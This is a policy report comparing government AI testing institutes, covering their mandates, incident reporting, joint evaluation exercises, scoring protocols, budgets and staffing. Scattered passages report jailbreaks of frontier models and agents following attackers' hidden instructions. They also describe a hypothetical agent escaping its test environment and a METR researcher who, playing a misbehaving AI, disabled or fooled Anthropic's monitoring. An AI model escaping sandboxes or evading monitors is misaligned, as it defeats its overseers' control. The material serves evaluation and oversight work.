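| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | No law of its own |
| Chain of command | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | One department throughout |
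| Leadership | Two directors left between April and July 2026 | A change of director, with little effect on its work |
| Publishing | Halted in June 2026 | Continues, with Zero Energy in December 2026 |
| Company agreements | Voluntary, with five companies | Voluntary, with at least one important model missed |

Several things might explain the difference between the two bodies, but legal status can't, since neither has a statute behind it. British civil servants usually stay in their jobs when the government changes, while a new American president replaces thousands of senior officials. Britain's government also seems to have had less internal rivalry over AI testing, perhaps because fewer British companies and agencies have a stake in the result. The British institute had more money too.

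The British institute has also had more political support than the US centre. Both parties that have governed Britain since 2023 wanted it to exist and treated it as a national achievement. The US centre kept its agreements through the change to a new administration, which had cancelled the order behind it and disliked the word "safety" in its name. Its worst losses came more than a year later, when powerful officials had decided that its work mattered and several of them wanted control of it. Nobody knows how the British institute would cope with a minister who wanted to close it or a security agency that wanted to absorb it.

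The lack of legal power is also a weakness in Britain. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but testing was still voluntary two years later. A future minister could end the institute's public reports with an instruction like the one Cairncross gave.

### Designing a mandate that lasts

The comparison suggests that a government setting up a testing body should first settle the chain of command. One minister or agency head should be responsible for the body, and a public document should name the person who can stop or delay a report. This costs almost nothing and needs no legislation. Britain has had roughly this arrangement for three years, and the American troubles grew as more officials became involved.

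Publication needs its own rule, because officials can otherwise halt it without explaining why. The rule could require the body to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of a model's release. An official withholding a summary would have to sign a written reason and send it, with the full report, to a committee of the legislature. Under this rule, Cairncross could still have held back details that would help an attacker. But he would have had to defend each decision separately, and members of Congress wouldn't have needed to ask in August why the reports had stopped.

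Secret and public work can also go to different bodies. The June 2025 mission gave the centre unclassified evaluations, and the June 2026 order gave the NSA a classified test. These could complement each other, with the NSA testing for the most sensitive cyber abilities and the centre publishing what it can about everything else. Instead, the administration stopped the centre's unclassified evaluations when it started the NSA's classified test.

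A fixed term of four or five years for the director would make a dismissal more visible and politically harder. A permanent deputy from the civil service could keep projects going when the director leaves, which seems to be much of what protected the British institute. The department, not the director personally, should sign the agreements with companies and publish at least their dates and the names of the parties, which would have made the May announcement harder to erase.

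A statute could set out the body's purpose, the director's term and the duty to publish, but it can't make a president fill the director's post promptly or make Congress provide enough money every year. A detailed law might also become outdated quickly, because the main worry in the field has changed several times since 2023. It would be better for the law to specify who decides and what they must publish, and to let the body choose its own tests.

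A law can compel companies to submit their models for testing without protecting the body that tests them. One example is the American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models, and information about their training and safety tests, before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

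The bill would end testers' dependence on companies' consent, which has troubled every testing body so far. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can't do the job instead because they lack the capacity and security clearances. But the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would do the testing, so the centre could still lack a clear role. The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an agency with too few testers would in effect approve models by missing deadlines.

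The politics may become more favourable. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can hold hearings on the missing reports without the president's agreement. Members of both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting.

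A president can veto a law that limits his control of the centre. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Supporters might do better to attach a short provision to the annual defence bill, as lawmakers are now trying to do with limits on chip exports. A provision that established the centre in law, gave its director a fixed term and required it to publish would burden companies much less than compulsory reviews. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to put such a centre into law.

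## Agreeing on terms and tests

A law can make a testing centre publish its results, but other people can use those results only if they know what the centre's words and numbers mean. Partners in a joint safety body may disagree about definitions, such as what counts as an incident, and more testing won't settle that. They may also measure differently, so that two teams get different scores from the same model, or they may accept the same score but disagree about whether it should delay a launch.

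### What the words mean

Engineers usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing a system from doing harm and "AI security" to mean protecting the system from attackers, but the "security" in the UK institute's name refers to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that grants access "for security testing" might therefore expect the institute to check its defences against theft, while the institute plans to check whether the model could help a terrorist. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes a similar problem with "human oversight" and "responsible AI", which countries widely endorse but interpret according to their own political priorities.

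"Incident" causes more practical trouble, because people have to act on it quickly. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Continuously, mostly before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
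| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a company, which notifies an authority | Mainly the affected company's own teams |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Why people do it | Mutual trust | Usually a legal duty | Urgent need |

Imagine several laboratories and a regulator set up a single channel for urgent warnings, formal reports and accounts of near misses. On a Friday night, one laboratory finds that an AI agent has left its test environment and reached an outside server. The laboratory's lawyers hold the message back until Monday, because anything sent through the channel may count as a formal report. Its rivals, whose agents may have the same weakness, go the weekend without a warning. The regulator receives the message along with 200 accounts of false alarms and near misses, and doesn't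 notice it until Wednesday. Nobody has warned the server's owner, because everyone on the channel assumed someone else would.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty, that broad definitions bury serious reports among minor ones, and that requiring reports doesn't ensure that anyone has the staff to respond. Short deadlines can also make reports unreliable if the authority expects a full explanation of the cause.

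The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so its advice to define incidents narrowly, with their help, also suits them. Instead of narrowing the definition, a regulator could ask for the known facts within a day and an analysis of the cause a month later. It could also ask for a yearly count of near misses, which would reveal an increase without requiring details of each one. Still, the Forum has a good case for separate channels. The nuclear industry's INPO similarly kept its reviews private but made sure reportable defects reached the regulator.

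### When a model counts as dangerous

A safety framework sets out the precautions a company will take when its models reach certain levels of ability. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, knew of three published frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and saw little consensus on what a framework should contain.

Companies revise these documents often, but the 2025 versions show that two laboratories can set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" for biology if it meaningfully helped a novice (someone with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set its threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic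 technical background, such as a science degree, both to make or obtain such a weapon and to deploy it. A model that helped with production but not deployment might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

OpenAI's fixed baseline also matters, because if testers compare each new model with whatever is already on the market, each one may seem to add only a little danger even as the total grows.

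The two companies differed more on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covered models that removed existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level included models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold then, but had committed to keep assessing the risk. In 2026 the US government added another threshold, for "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency's test for it is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a model that OpenAI calls "Critical" also meets it.

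A phrase such as "significantly help" combines how much a model helps, which testers can measure, with a judgement about how much help is too much. Laboratories could keep their own judgements and still agree on who is getting the help, what that person is trying to do, and what testers compare the model with.

### The network's joint testing exercises

The International Network (now NAAIMES) has run at least three exercises in which several institutes tested the same models. It ran them mainly to improve testing methods, so they are unusually good evidence about why results differ.

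In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose well-known public tests because it wanted to study the testing process. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer.

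| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much reasoning it allowed. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

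The SQuAD2.0 gap had a different cause. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British team gave basic instructions and no examples. Neither team had made a mistake, so debugging couldn't remove the difference. The British score shows what the model does with little help, and the American score shows what it can do after some effort.

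The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had supplied all the reasoning examples in English.

The second exercise, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* dates to February 2025, focused on language. Singapore led it, joined by Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but this time not the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model judged each answer, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

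On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. Results were worst on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

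The judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of the Japanese cases, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was a question about whether a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The judge, unlike the human reviewer, accepted an answer that included legal and ethical considerations but also described what condition the hair had to be in.

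Even a good translation can change what a prompt tests. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers found that one prompt about violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

The same nine participants then tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The European Commission announced the results on 17 July 2025 in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts in detail.

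Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers far more often than in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Some agents began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. The human reviewers failed them for starting, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished. The human reviewers also found some tasks hard to classify, such as sending a doctor personal data without removing the names.

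A good safety score may partly reflect a lack of ability, so testers need to measure both safety and ability. One model did 8 points better on leaks in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team concluded that it was worse at following the instructions attackers had hidden in its Farsi material, rather than more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

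The UK led the other part, on cyberattacks. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models on the 40 professional-level hacking challenges in Cybench and 79 tasks from Intercode. The better model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and about 10% on Cybench. The teams varied the instructions, the tools, the randomness of the answers and the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The choice of task set mattered more than any of these changes. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped. More randomness hurt one of the models, though the main analysis and the summary differ on which one.

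The testers caused some of the failures. In one task, the instructions referred to encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of the other's. The faults didn't necessarily cause all those failures, but anyone comparing the two models should know about them.

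In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint test of how agents leak data in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

### Joint tests before release

The network's exercises used models that were already public, so they couldn't show how well institutes work together before a launch. The UK and US institutes tried joint pre-launch testing in late 2024, first with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then with OpenAI's o1. For Claude, they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber and software abilities and of safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Digital Watch reports that the testers used jailbreaks to get answers the model should have withheld.

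Separate tests cover more than the same test run twice. But if one team had made a mistake like the one in Singapore's GSM8K run, the other would have had no matching score to check it against. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same problem when they tested each other's models in 2025, because they looked for different things.

The two governments have continued to work together, partly on methods. Their institutes wrote a paper on analysing test logs, which the network recommends in its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They have also jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, which they could do without a company granting access because the model's weights are published. In December 2025 the US centre hosted network members in San Diego, where, according to NIST, they reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests.

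### One attempt or five

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. Institute A allows one attempt at each task, while Institute B allows up to five and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, regardless of the others.

A should report about 20 solved tasks. For B, the chance that all five attempts at a task fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 0.67, and B should report about 67. Luck would usually move either result by less than 10 points, so it can't explain the gap. Both institutes have done their work correctly, but a minister who saw only the headlines might think one had made a mistake.

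There is also no general formula for turning A's figure into B's, because the answer depends on how the model's ability is spread across the tasks:

| The model's chance of success per attempt | A reports | B reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% on every task | 20 | 67 |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20 | 46 |
| 100% on 20 tasks, 0% on the rest | 20 | 20 |

Real models can be inconsistent on many tasks. In the network's cyber exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models ten times on each Intercode task. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 57% of the tasks, and the other did so in 49%.

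The institutes can solve the problem by recording each attempt. B could then also report how many tasks the model solved on the first try, which should be about 20, and readers could compare that directly with A's result. The 67 is more relevant when an attacker can retry without penalty, and the 20 when one failed attempt would alert the defenders.

### What a shared protocol must fix

A protocol is the written procedure for a test. The NAAIMES guide, published in July 2026 for third-party evaluators, recommends that evaluators who want to compare results always score them in the same way. They may vary the prompts and settings to find the best that each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

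Drawing on the guide and the exercises, a protocol for comparing results should cover at least these points:

| Subject | What to agree on or record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version, who hosts it, whether safeguards are on | Different hosts may run the same model with different abilities |
| Instructions | Prompts, worked examples, tools | SQuAD2.0 scores ranged from 73 to 83 |
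| Effort | Attempts, token limit, reasoning setting, randomness | The same model can score 20 or 67 |
| Scoring | What counts as a pass, who or what judges, human checks | Judge models disagreed with people in up to 41% of cases |
| Test environment | Software version, known faults, full logs | A wrong file name caused failures |
| Uncertainty | Number of tasks and repeats, margin of error | With 156 tasks, two points are only about three tasks |

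The guide also says evaluators should keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from those that produce the final score. Otherwise, they may end up with prompts that work well only on the questions they have already seen. As a starting point, the guide suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. It also recommends preregistration, in which the testers agree on their methods and aims before they collect data. This makes it harder to choose the more convenient scoring rule afterwards.

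This applies mainly to fairly simple tests that a computer can mark. The guide doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or the interpretation of results, so it would have been limited help with Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated company network. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

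### What result should trigger action

Partners can agree on a whole test protocol and still not know how to respond to a given score. France's institute advises evaluators to be clear from the start about which results would change the next step, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

Suppose a company and the two institutes agree that a launch must wait for stronger safeguards if the model solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks. The model can launch under A's method but has to wait under B's. The partners haven't really agreed on a threshold, because they didn't choose a method. The rule should include the method, for example "at least 50 tasks within five attempts".

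The agreement should also limit retesting. A model that solves 55% of such tasks in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50% on a single test. If the company can ask for three tests and use the lowest score, the chance rises to about 35%. The partners should decide before the first test how many repeats they will allow and how they will combine the results.

No experiment can show that 50 is the right number, because the choice depends on how much risk the public should bear, what the model is good for, and how well other defences work. Adan and colleagues would not have the network decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. That seems right for a group of technical institutes, but a minister, regulator or company board then has to choose the number and take responsibility for it.

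### Whether to standardise tests now

Shared tests can keep a weak method in use, because changing it makes new results hard to compare with old ones. When the network used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 in 2024, it already thought they were probably too easy to distinguish strong models. It could later have used its agent exercise to justify a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens, since a higher limit made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and NAAIMES cites British work in which higher token limits raised success rates on cyber tasks. A limit fixed in 2025 could have made later models look safer than they were.

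Once a test is well known, a company can deliberately train a model for it, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. The institutes put the questions from the multilingual exercise online, which lets anyone repeat the work but also means developers can collect them as training data. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, though outsiders then can't check whether the questions are any good. As a compromise, Canada's institute proposes that evaluators state their aims and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details, such as dangerous biological or cyber data and what they learned from jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute also summarises this proposal.

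A common test creates blind spots for institutes as well as laboratories. If all three institutes had used the UK's basic instructions on SQuAD2.0, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 73, and nobody would have learned that the model could reach 83. NAAIMES describes a related danger with automated marking, which can lead evaluators to test abilities that a machine can score easily rather than the ones they most want to understand.

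Adan and colleagues, however, argue that common procedures make it easier for governments to run evaluations and for companies to work with evaluators in several countries. The GSM8K episode supports this argument, because the teams found the error only after running the same test and getting different answers.

The best arrangement for now is probably to agree on how to report results but keep several tests. Institutes could all record the points in the protocol above, whatever tests they run. They might also spend a fifth of their testing time on a common set of tasks, to catch errors, and the rest on tests of their own design. They could replace part of the common set every year. This costs more than a single standard test, but common reporting would at least let the institutes see where their work overlaps.

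A regulator that can fine companies needs firmer tests, because a company must be able to find out whether it is complying with the law. The regulator could fix the method and the threshold for a year at a time, and also run other tests that the company hasn't seen.

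## Working across large differences in money, staff and computing power

Writing tests that a company hasn't seen takes skilled people, computing power and money, and the partners in a joint safety body have very different amounts of each. A large gap limits what the weaker partner can find out, so anyone setting up a partnership should measure the gap before deciding who does what.

### How large the gap is

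Britain's AISI publishes its yearly budget, and the Associated Press reported the American centre's in November 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* covers the budgets other governments had announced by 2024. CNBC (2026) took its figures for METR from METR's latest tax filing and an announcement in August 2026. The figure for Anthropic is the weakest because it comes from The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*, which gives no source for it.

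| Organisation | Money | What the figure measures | Staff | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | £66 million (about $88 million) | Budget for one financial year, 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | AISI |
| US centre | $10 million | Yearly allocation, 2026 | Around a dozen in 2024 | Associated Press; Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Five years, 2024 to 2029 | Not given | Centre for Future Generations |
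| Singapore's institute | S$50 million | Set-up grant, 2022 | Not given | Centre for Future Generations |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up money, 2024 | Not given | Centre for Future Generations |
| METR | $13.6 million | Contributions in 2024 | Not given | CNBC |
| METR | About $71 million | Commitments over six months, reported August 2026 | Fewer than 50 full-time | CNBC |
| Anthropic | More than $12 billion | Operating expenses, 2025 | Leading laboratories employ thousands | The AZB; CNBC |

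Several of these figures are easy to misread. Canada's money covers five years, or about C$10 million a year. Singapore's grant started a research centre that became the country's AI safety institute two years later, and the amount left isn't public. The EU's AI Office has to enforce a law as well as test models. METR's $71 million is in pledges that donors may pay over several years, so its income hasn't necessarily grown fivefold since 2024.

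The British figures cause the most confusion. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute got £240 million in June 2025, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts its total government backing at £360 million. Mistaking that total for a yearly budget would make British spending seem 48 times as high as American spending. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, though at $1.33 to the pound it is closer to one-ninth.

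In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't give the period the money covers. The institute's yearly budget would rise to about £106 million if it spread the money over three years, and would nearly triple if it had to spend it all in one.

Anthropic's expenses were about 136 times the UK institute's budget, but they included the cost of building and running Claude. A fairer comparison would count only Anthropic's spending on testing, which must be far less.

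### When the weaker partner can't check what it is told

Outside evaluators can test how a finished model behaves, but the company holds many of the facts needed to interpret the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made the evaluators more confident that their measurements weren't misleading. METR would probably have had trouble detecting a wrong answer.

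A similar problem came up in early 2026, when METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies catch bad behaviour partly by monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is risky if they have trained the reasoning to look readable whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. The evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes the companies' statements that they hadn't done this intentionally. METR also ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, so it didn't rely only on those statements.

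Better access partly made up for METR's small size. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher also concluded that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they could have read the attacker's notes. METR would have been very unlikely to learn either of these things from a questionnaire.

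The UK institute's level of access is less clear. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, while the institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if access differs between companies, or covers safeguards but not training.

Small teams may also have to settle for shallow checks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way, and an evaluator will find it only by reading all the agent's steps, which takes much longer.

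### When models arrive faster than testers can test them

Suppose a testing body has ten evaluators, and each model needs four of them for three weeks. The body can test two models at once, with two evaluators left over, so it can finish at most six models in nine weeks.

Now suppose laboratories send it six models in nine weeks, and plan to launch each one three weeks after sending it. Whether the body keeps up depends on when the models arrive:

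| When the six models arrive | Reports ready by launch | Late reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two at the start of weeks 1, 4 and 7 | 6 | None |
| One every week and a half | 6 | None |
| Three at the start of week 1, three at the start of week 4 | 3 | Three, each three weeks late |
| All six at the start of week 1 | 2 | Two are three weeks late, two are six weeks late |

The total hides the problem. When the models arrive three at a time, the body still finishes six reports in nine weeks, but half of them come after the launch. A minister who looked only at the yearly number of evaluations would see nothing wrong. (With one model every week and a half, the last report is ready a week and a half after the nine weeks end, but still in time for its launch.)

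When three models arrive together, the body has three bad options. It can ask a company to wait, but can't require it to. It can leave one model untested. Or it can spread its ten people across all three models. Full tests would take 36 person-weeks, and ten people can supply only 30 in three weeks, so each model would get at most five-sixths of a full test, even if a virus specialist could fill in for a hacking specialist.

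Hiring two more people would create a third team and remove the delay. But with six models to test in nine weeks, the twelve evaluators would be busy only two-thirds of the time, and a finance ministry might well call that waste. If illness keeps three of the original ten away, only one full team remains, so losing less than a third of the staff halves the number of models they can test.

Signs of this strain have appeared in Britain. According to Babel's *FT*, which relays a Financial Times report of September 2026, several institute staff had to take sick leave because of stress, and four other people said that tight testing deadlines were affecting the staff. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, relaying the same report, adds that morale had fallen. The accounts are anonymous. The deadlines may be only part of the cause, because the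 staff were also worried about what the models could do.

Testers rarely disclose how many days they had with a model before its release, so it is hard to tell how often they run out of time. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and it ran the Zero Energy test within four days. Short tests can still find serious faults. In spring 2026 the institute's staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

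The work per model is also likely to grow as safeguards improve. A universal jailbreak is a general way around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), reports that the time the institute's staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. In the example above, if each test took four weeks instead of three, the two teams would finish four models in nine weeks instead of six.

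*The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calling testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven suggests that testers give companies estimated testing times, and that companies submit models at regular intervals that fit their development schedules. That would help with planning, but a company that wants to answer a rival's launch will still be tempted to send its model early and ask for a quick result.

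### Where the trained staff go

Companies that build frontier models value evaluators who have learned how to test them. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, offers salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. To compete at the top level, the institute adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to base pay of £74,605, nearly doubling it. It also pays about £21,600 into the employee's pension.

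The companies can still pay far more than the institute. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. According to Haven, leading private-sector researchers could earn nearly $1 million in 2024. That is about five times the institute's top salary in 2026.

The pay gap extends beyond engineers. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) reports that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics runs from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. When Hashim wrote, several prominent economists and philosophers had just left universities for AI companies. Hashim thinks access may attract such people even more than money, because the most important decisions about AI happen inside the companies, out of public view.

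The best-known person to leave a government institute is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, who left in February 2025. By July, ABC News' *Funders commit $1B toward developing AI tools for frontline workers* was quoting her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, a team that gives non-profits access to the company's technology. Her move wasn't improper, but a director who may later want a job at a laboratory has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Associated Press also mentions departures from the US centre but gives no number, so we can't tell how many people went to companies.

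People also move from AI companies to government. The UK institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times had reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

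More money wouldn't solve the whole problem, because few people have the right skills. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If every testing body doubled its budget next year, the money might mostly go toward higher salaries for the same small group of people.

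### Depending on the partner under test

The weaker partner may also depend on the stronger one to keep operating. Every testing body already relies on laboratories for unreleased models, as Britain's institute found when it didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release.

Computing credits create another kind of dependence. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry association techUK, reports that a new national initiative on AI and biological threats will receive £165 million from the government, plus up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The initiative is separate from the institute, but if it uses all the credits, the companies will have supplied more than half of its resources by value, in a form it can spend only on their models.

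Credits cost a company less than their face value, because the company sets the price. There is no evidence that the credits have softened any finding, and the initiative may need the companies' models anyway. The risk is that its staff design their work around free access, then have to start again if a company withdraws it after a dispute.

The same worry is greater when a laboratory pays its evaluators directly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after it publishes unfavourable findings. Anthropic, which pays for some of its outside evaluators, thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

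### Dividing the work

Specialisation lets each partner use its limited staff time for what it does best. A small institute may have something that a rich one lacks, such as reviewers who speak Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK split the International Network's agent exercise by specialism. The exercise is good evidence that institutes can divide a test, though no government is known to have based a decision on a partner's share of the testing.

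The division of labour may also leave the weaker institutes further behind. Some laboratories told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work. If good work brings an institute more access, and that access improves its work, institutes that start late may never catch up.

Britain's latest offer could increase that dependence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham opened up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. A government with no testers of its own could then get a good evaluation within weeks. But if a company stopped giving Britain its models, every country that relied on the institute would lose its evaluations at the same time. A smaller government should therefore keep at least one or two people who can read a British report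 critically and ask for the missing details.

### Sharing tools and people

Open tools save newcomers from building their own software. The UK institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and says at least one government unit uses it. RAND (2024), an American research non-profit, promised that the tools from its joint project with METR would significantly lower the barrier for new organisations.

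There is evidence that other bodies adopt these tools, but not yet that the tools improve their findings. An institute with Inspect still needs a model and has to know what to test. Users also depend on the tool's owner to maintain it, and a fault in the tool may affect all of them. In the network's first exercise, Singapore and the US got different scores because they used different answer-reading software. That disagreement exposed the problem, and it would not have appeared if everyone had used the same faulty software.

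Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, transfer skills that aren't written down in manuals. In September 2025 the British and American governments committed to "exchanging talent" between their institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement that could lead to exchanges with Australia. Neither announcement gives a number of people or a date, so they are evidence only of intentions.

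The nuclear industry is a better test, since INPO relies heavily on staff borrowed from power companies and has kept the industry's support. In the staffing example, two borrowed evaluators would be enough for the third team, but the lender would be two people short, which a small institute may not be able to manage. Evaluators from a laboratory might also have to judge a product of the company they'll return to, though they could reasonably test other companies' models instead.

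### Sharing computers and money

Britain pools computing power nationally, and AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public machines. That figure is the value of equipment shared with other researchers, so it doesn't measure how much computing the institute could do when demand is high. Public computers are most useful for testing open-weight models and developing new methods. A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, so the developer still controls it even if the government has more computers.

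The Alignment Project, which the UK institute launched in July 2025, pools money and computing power for research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at more than £15 million and lists Canada's institute, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities among its backers. The UK government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and Amazon computing credits worth up to £5 million.

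Amazon's computing credits allow experiments that most universities couldn't afford, but the recipients depend on a company that develops frontier models itself. Pooling money from several backers weakens each one's influence without removing it. One of ten equal backers can withdraw only a tenth of the money, but if one company provides all the computing, its withdrawal stops every experiment that needs it.

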